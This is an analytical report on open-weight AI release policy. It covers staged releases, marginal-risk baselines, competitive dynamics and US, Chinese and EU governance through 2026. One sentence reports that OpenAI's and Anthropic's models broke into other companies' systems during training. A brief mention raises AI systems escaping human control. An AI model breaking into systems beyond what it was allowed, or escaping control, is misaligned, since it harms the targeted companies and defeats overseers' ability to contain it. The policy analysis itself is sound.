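The main criticism of the plan was that other people could build the model themselves. Between OpenAI's last two releases, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. The group argued that OpenAI's delay didn't protect people because GPT-2 wasn't hard to copy.

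But most of the people who could copy GPT-2 had held back. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and nobody had yet published a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his but changed his mind after talking to researchers. So a voluntary norm lasted about six months among people with little to gain from breaking it, until one team broke it. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably find such a norm harder to keep.

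### Steps by size, by audience and by date

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. A developer can also stage a release by audience, letting a few trusted people use the finished model before everyone else, or by date, holding the weights back for a set time. These methods differ in how many irreversible steps they involve. OpenAI could not take back any version of GPT-2 once it had published it. A developer that gives early users access through its own servers can withdraw that access at any point until it publishes the weights.

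Thinking Machines proposes a sequence of this kind. Defenders first use the model through the company's service to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone considers publishing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning lets users do more harm than ordinary access, but the company can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage.

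A developer that releases a model to one audience at a time can reverse a step only while it controls every copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. According to the same paper, serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

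Early testers chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose the testers instead.

Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave other users access through its own service, and released the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a practical example of careful release. Z.ai wrote the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, and three of the contributors work for Z.ai, so they were describing their own company's decision.

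Axios reported that Z.ai announced the two-week delay while it was still testing, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to stop the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in open weights, but it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

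### Waiting until society is ready

The two main arguments for releasing models in stages are that the developer gets evidence at each step about how people misuse the model, and that defenders have time to prepare between steps.

The first argument is stronger for releasing a model to more people in steps than for releasing larger models in steps. A developer that hosts the model can see what users ask for, whereas OpenAI had to look for misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. Evidence from a small model may also be a poor guide to a larger one that can do something new. If nobody uses a model to break into browsers because it isn't good enough, that is no reason to trust a successor that can do it.

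*Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay from the time of Meta's Llama 2, turns the second argument into a rule that a company may publish a model only after it has identified the new kinds of harm the model would allow, disclosed them, and helped society become robust to them. Its testers would fine-tune the model, connect it to other tools and let it call on the best closed systems, since attackers could do the same. If the model could write convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of people, for example, a good free detector would have to be widely available before release.

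The idea comes from computer security. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data hasn't been altered, it announced the problem, gave people 90 days to stop using the method and then published the details. The essay's rule for AI has no such deadline. The company waits until protection is in place, even if that takes ten years, and never publishes if no protection is possible.

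The essay's author expects the rule to change nothing for Llama 2, because the model probably allowed no significant new harms. For much stronger models, the rule might amount to a ban "with extra steps". The author sees this as an advantage, since the rule would be strict only if open models turned out to be harmful.

One commenter replied that the rule would ban almost everything, because no one can show that a model allows no new harm when people may combine it with any tool. The commenter added that nobody would have a reason to finish the protective work, while a company that knows an exploit will be published in 90 days has a strong reason to do so. The author suggested fining companies that delayed, but endorsed the whole proposal only about halfway. The author mainly doubted whether testers could foresee what millions of users would find, or what an open model could do with the help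 of a closed one released a few months later.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, assumes that dangerous abilities will spread. She points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly after the first model reaches it, so keeping that level away from everyone would require increasingly intrusive controls. She recommends treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

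Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, for reducing the harm an AI ability does at a given level of spread. Reducing harm this way helps regardless of which company releases a model first.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. She warns that the buffer could still be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also doesn't think the strategy would work well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

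### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, defenders have that long to find the flaws a new closed model can exploit, write the fixes and get people to install them. Large software companies can do much of this in time if they have access to the closed model, as Mozilla did. The 90 days Google allowed for SHA-1 is also shorter than that lag, but that case involved one known flaw, and people could switch to existing alternatives.

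Installing the fixes is probably the slowest part. Browsers update themselves, but hospitals and power companies may run old equipment that they can't easily switch off or replace. Toner suggests a large programme to teach such organisations about AI-driven attacks and help them change how they work, along with plans for recovering from a major attack. A government could write the recovery plans within seven months. It could hardly retrain a whole industry in that time, but it could start with the organisations whose failure would do the most damage.

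Preparing for biological threats takes longer. Officials could tighten the rules for screening DNA orders and begin stockpiling protective equipment within a few months if they already had the legal powers and the money. Toner also mentions a universal flu vaccine and better outbreak detection, which take years.

These longer projects have to start from a forecast. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its tests showed models "on the cusp" of being able to do this. If she was right, governments had well over a year to prepare before the open models of late 2026 appeared.

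Defenders also have to prepare for several models at once. At the recent pace of one leading closed release every 51 days, two to four more closed models would appear during a buffer of four to seven months. Some would bring new abilities and start another buffer before the first had ended. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would lengthen the first buffer by only 7 to 12%.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

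Most developers that test open models before release ask how much harm the new model would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to answer this for one kind of misuse at a time. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then the existing risk and the defences against it. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the addition, and finally states the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

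The method guards against blaming a model for what people could do without it. In 2024, open language models could accurately describe dangerous pathogens, but so could websites. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies were incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open models at the time added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an image model on a particular victim and run it at home.

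They note that the method isn't enough on its own to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

How much risk a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with the risks and defences that exist without open models, so a developer can't justify its sixth open model by pointing to the first five. Developers often compare it with the open models already available instead. Wallace and colleagues gave this second comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company couldn't intervene after publishing the weights. Thinking Machines relied on the same comparison for Inkling, though it called the result "important but not sufficient".

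Comparing a new model with existing open ones makes sense for a single release, but in a series, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and a rule lets each new model beat the best existing one by up to 5 points. After six releases, the best open model could score 70 without anyone having broken the rule. A fixed limit of 60 would have allowed the first four of those releases and stopped the fifth.

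OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2. It was reassured that the full model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the August version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between a developer's successive open releases as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the problem a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions eventually lead to an unacceptably dangerous release.

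A rule that allowed no gain would, in theory, prevent small increases from adding up. But tests of dangerous ability are noisy, and a developer may treat a 5-point lead as a tie because it could be chance. Six such mistakes in a row would have the same effect as six releases under the 5-point rule. If one company publishes a stronger model without testing it, every company that does test can also release models that match it.

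Open and closed models can also tie at a worrying level of capability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests in 2025, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Tse and colleagues also warn that small risks add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review the total periodically. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. They set the danger limits lower for open models than for closed ones because the developer can't watch users and attackers can remove the safeguards. But part of their own framework has a moving baseline, because they recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier rises, each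 year's models can be more dangerous than the last and still qualify for light checks.

### If a rival would publish it anyway

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that someone else would soon release a similar one. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, withholding the developer's own model delays availability by only four months. The developer also gives up users, and researchers and defenders go without the model during that time.

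Companies sometimes publish what a rival considers too risky to publish. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks and was free to download. Those benchmarks didn't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but Anthropic's caution hadn't kept models of similar general ability from being released openly.

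Still, an extra four months can matter a lot. That would double a four-month buffer, and defenders could use the time to install fixes that otherwise wouldn't be ready.

The defence also fails when every company uses it. Suppose four companies reach the same dangerous level four months apart. Each of the first three calculates that withholding its model would delay public access by only four months. Together, though, their decisions determine whether the public gets such a model immediately or waits a year for the fourth company's.

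This works only if the companies in the middle hold back too. If the second company will publish regardless of what others do, the first gains only four months by holding back. The defence is therefore reasonable for a company that knows its nearest rival is committed to publishing, but weak for one that only assumes so, since the rival may be assuming the same about it.

A release can also help a rival produce its next model sooner. The rival can distil the published model, study how it was built, or cite it to pass a relative test that its own model would have failed before the release. GPT-2 is a small example. Gokaslan and colleagues adapted code from Grover, another group's published language model, and reused the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI's early releases thus gave them some help in publishing their own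 model before OpenAI released its largest. Solaiman and colleagues had acknowledged that secrecy could no longer protect the larger models once OpenAI had described and released the smaller one.

One release may help rivals only slightly, but the help accumulates. If open models improve by one level every four months, the sixth level arrives 20 months after the first. If each release shortens the wait for the next by a month, the sixth level arrives after 15 months. Nobody knows how much time one release actually saves a rival, and a small model well behind the best open ones may save almost none.

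### Three rules applied to the releases since 2025

Relative tests, fixed thresholds and minimum delays would have given quite different verdicts on recent open models. The relative test used here allows only a small gain in dangerous ability over the best open model. The fixed threshold forbids publishing a model that can build a working attack on a major browser with little human help. The minimum delay requires six months between the first closed model at a given level and the first open one. The verdicts are rough judgements based on the published tests and lags.

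| Open model | Relative test | Fixed threshold | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Unclear | Allowed | About two months later |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Borderline | Probably allowed | About seven weeks later |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | October 2026 |

The relative test is stricter here than its critics might expect. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open models, so it would have failed an honest comparison with them. But the test would have prevented its release only if Z.ai had used it, and once Z.ai published the weights, the test became easier for other developers to pass. Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably have passed in October, whether or not it would have passed in July.

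The fixed threshold would have allowed the release of almost all of these models, including some very good ones, and blocked GLM-5.3, which later broke into Firefox. But that depends on the threshold's exact wording. GLM-5.3 built slightly fewer complete exploits than Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, so a limit set at Mythos Preview's score would not have blocked it. This is a practical reason for the lower limits that Tse and colleagues want for open models. Z.ai would also have needed to run a realistic attack on a browser before release, since Epoch AI's Firefox results came out about two months afterward.

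A six-month delay would have held GLM-5.3 back for another month or two, and the extra time would have helped only if defenders had used it. Epoch AI found the previously unknown Firefox flaw by running the published model, so a longer delay might have postponed that discovery.

A delay is easier to enforce than a threshold because it needs less agreement about danger. Someone still has to decide which closed model an open one matches, and for GLM-5.2 the answer depended on the test. A delay also postpones harmless models, so it would make more sense to delay only models that cross a threshold.

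A threshold also shouldn't stay fixed. Toner's point about falling costs means that other developers will eventually reach any level one company refuses to publish, so even a firm limit mostly delays the release of such models. Tse and colleagues let the limit depend on how much harm society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable in another. If the limit rose only when hospitals had updated their systems, or when DNA companies screened their orders, a rival's release alone couldn't raise it, which would avoid the boiling-frog problem. Somebody would have to certify that this work was finished, and *Thoughts on open source AI* has only question marks where it should name that body.

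## Who can stop the next open release, and should they?

Only the developer and its own government can directly stop an open release, and only before the weights are published. After that, governments can still pressure the companies that host or use the model. In 2026 the US government left open models out of its pre-release tests, and it has no direct authority over the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest ones.

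### The least cautious developer

If several companies could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, the ability becomes public when the first of them publishes. A company that holds back changes this only if it would have been first, and then it delays the ability only until the next company publishes.

More developers also mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose ten companies each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The chance would be lower if the companies relied on the same tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

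OpenAI's long gap after gpt-oss shows that one company can achieve little by holding back. Chinese open models overtook the best Western ones during that gap, so attackers had little need for a new model from OpenAI. A US law against strong open releases would probably have made little difference to them either.

Withholding a model matters much more when its developer is the only one near the frontier that publishes weights. Z.ai was nearly in that position with GLM-5.3, which was still the best open model at hacking in October. If Z.ai had withheld it in August, attackers would probably have gone at least six weeks without a downloadable model as capable at hacking.

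The developer whose decision to withhold a model matters most can differ from one danger to another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than most open models at programming but poorly at building exploits, so withholding it would have done less to slow hackers.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, who considered acting against Chinese open models. In response, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By early August there were 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier company that had declined, according to *Anthropic's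 lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also argue that open weights help security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and more people can find and fix a model's flaws if they can examine it.

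The economic argument supports small open models better than it supports the strongest ones. The signatories recommend saving frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. A hospital that took this advice would rarely need the weights of a frontier model. The security argument does require strong open models, and it is the one Anthropic disagrees with most.

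Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company post. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he thought open weights were at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against that virus would take years, even if the effort went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID vaccine programme.

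Amodei wants the US to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests covering hacking, biology and alignment before release. Of these measures, only the tests directly target the release of a finished model, and he does not say what should happen when a model fails. If developers could not release the weights of models that failed, his policy would ban some open models without banning open models as a category.

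Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake, including Anthropic, whose proposals would hold back some of its cheapest competitors. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the big AI companies were sincere in wanting Chinese models to stay available. Signing the letter looks like only a small concession by Google and OpenAI, which also depend on closed models, because neither company had to publish anything.

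### The argument from concentration of power

If AI eventually does much of the work that now requires people, whoever controls the best systems could decide who may use them and on what terms. A few companies or a single government could have that control, and they would be very hard to remove if their opponents depended on the same systems. Nobody can take back open weights, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also gives people some protection from a company or government that wants to cut them off.

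Mark Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk in an August 2026 essay, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He wants a balance of power that favours individuals. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him calling open source a "positive and important force". He thinks open source prevents centralisation that could damage safety and the economy, and that restricting it would be a mistake.

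Lambert shares this worry. His other aim is scientific understanding, which most of the models in this dispute only partly serve because they are released without their training data and code.

Events in 2026 partly supported the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), so keeping the weights private had not kept those models under control. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models after its break-in also showed the risk of depending on them. A company that chooses who may use its best hacking model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, also influences whose software gets fixed first.

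Publishing weights doesn't spread power evenly, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. A company with 100,000 accelerators could run far more copies of Kimi K3 than a university could. Small models spread more widely but are weaker. They can free a person from depending on a supplier, though that person will still have far less power than the supplier.

The best open models are also about half a year behind the best closed ones. If a few months' lead is enough for a company to seize lasting power, a public copy of its earlier model may not prevent that. Supporters of open weights could reasonably answer that rivals six months behind have a much better chance of stopping it than rivals with nothing.

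A few people decide whether to publish a model. The board review that Zuckerberg has promised would be a check on Meta's executives, but it would give no say to the people who depend on Meta's models. Meta has already kept one generation of models closed, and its users can't make it publish the next.

A balance of power also works badly for some weapons. Two companies with equally good AI may restrain each other, but one person who releases a virus can do enormous harm even if everyone else has the same model. This seems the most serious objection to publishing a model with strong biological abilities. It is a weak objection to publishing a small model that lacks those abilities.

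Platformer points out that Zuckerberg's proposals match Meta's commercial interests. He wants to keep the chip controls that hold back Meta's Chinese rivals and to get legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta learn from stronger models. His argument could still be right, but his interests are a reason not to take his word for how large the risk from concentration is.

### The argument from Chinese dominance

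American companies already rely heavily on Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report that used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens Americans used on OpenRouter. The investigators found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

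Anysphere built a coding model for its product Cursor on a version of Kimi, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

China's lead could grow because its factories, logistics networks and robots that use AI produce data that developers can use to improve the models, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in The News International's *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The commission also thinks openness helps Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite having fewer chips. If American companies held back, more of the world would build on Chinese models, and American developers would have less influence over how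 people use AI and what precautions they take. Zuckerberg similarly argued that US restrictions benefit foreign laboratories, Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

The strongest version of this argument is for matching Chinese releases. An American model no more dangerous than the best Chinese one gives attackers almost nothing new, so withholding it would give up influence without making anyone much safer. One could plausibly defend Meta's Muse Spark Open this way, but not a model clearly better at hacking than anything from China.

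It is also unclear how much power the Chinese government gains when an American company downloads a Chinese model. Beijing can't switch off a copy in an American data centre. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing new models, but American users could keep using the old ones while they looked for replacements. Airbnb told Reuters that it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers.

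Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own machines. But Uren calls the congressional report "a bit handwavy" on this point. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss a problem, but that applies to any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies investigated, says it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

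OpenRouter's usage figures could make the Chinese share of model use look too low or too high. The congressional investigators think the figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter can't count requests to copies of a model that companies run privately. But it also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which could make the Chinese share look larger than it is.

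Amodei's main fear about China is instead that an authoritarian government could have more powerful AI than the US, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained secretly for the Chinese military. More American open models wouldn't prevent that, and Chinese developers could download and learn from them.

### What governments have done

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to act, but not to restrict their weights at that time. Two years later the evidence of danger was much better, at least in hacking, but federal policy still didn't restrict the weights.

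On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. The review is voluntary and involves no licence, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. On 4 August officials told American AI companies how the review would work. They exempted open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), including Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which cites Bloomberg.

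Officials said at the same meeting that they were considering whether to include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that exempt models might face review if their abilities increased sharply.

The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models. The review depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying "China doesn't care about that". Meta and other American developers presumably do care, so the government gave up a chance to test their models while it could still influence their release.

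The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so treating them identically would add paperwork without equal protection. The two do need different treatment after release, but a test before release is more valuable for an open model because its developer can't withdraw it.

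A U.S. House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of Chinese ones, including their safeguards and any help they give with weapons, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). None of the duties Evans's office lists would stop or delay a release.

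The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, comes closer to what Amodei wants. It would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could become part of a package eligible for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

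The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties with fines from August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that won't remove copies people have already downloaded.

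The EU's training-compute limit is a poor way to catch dangerous small models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per training token. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens, while a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion. A small model distilled from a dangerous large one could easily stay below it. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it would have to notice the danger first.

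### Acting before publication and after it

Governments can act earliest by limiting the chips that developers train on. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that require suppliers to get permission before selling advanced American chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). The threshold equals about 330 advanced NVIDIA chips, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

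This should hinder large models more than small ones. If the 330 chips were H100s running nonstop, they would need almost nine months to match the computing OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, but only about a month for gpt-oss-20b. Newer chips would be faster. Chip rules can't affect models that companies have already trained.

The other measures act later or reach fewer people.

| Measure | When it acts | Whom it affects | Latest reported status |
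|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips | Before training | Chinese developers | Rules issued in November 2026 |
| Curbs on distillation | Before or during training | Companies that copy closed models | House bill introduced; Treasury has raised sanctions |
| Government testing | Before publication | American developers of closed models | Voluntary; open models exempt |
| Liability for hosts | After publication | American companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
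| Disclosure of Chinese models | After publication | American companies that use them | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The liability plan would have let an American company host a Chinese model only if it guaranteed the model's security and accepted responsibility for any breach. That might encourage hosts to watch their customers, but it wouldn't affect anyone who ran the weights themselves. Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese models but wouldn't address misuse.

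Measures taken before publication therefore do much more to prevent misuse than those taken after it, and the case for stopping a release is strongest when the model would be the first open one with a seriously dangerous ability. Stopping a small model that is well behind the best open ones would deprive people of something useful and hardly hinder an attacker. Unlike a ban on all open weights, testing models before release could distinguish between these cases.

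Such a test needs China's cooperation. Amodei admits this, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. The Chinese government could stop a release by Z.ai or Moonshot AI far more easily than the US government could, but it would give up some of the foreign users that open models attract. A pandemic would also kill people in China, while China's government may care much less about an attack on a foreign company's computers. An agreement on biological weapons therefore looks easier to reach than one on hacking, where open models are already good enough to break into a browser.
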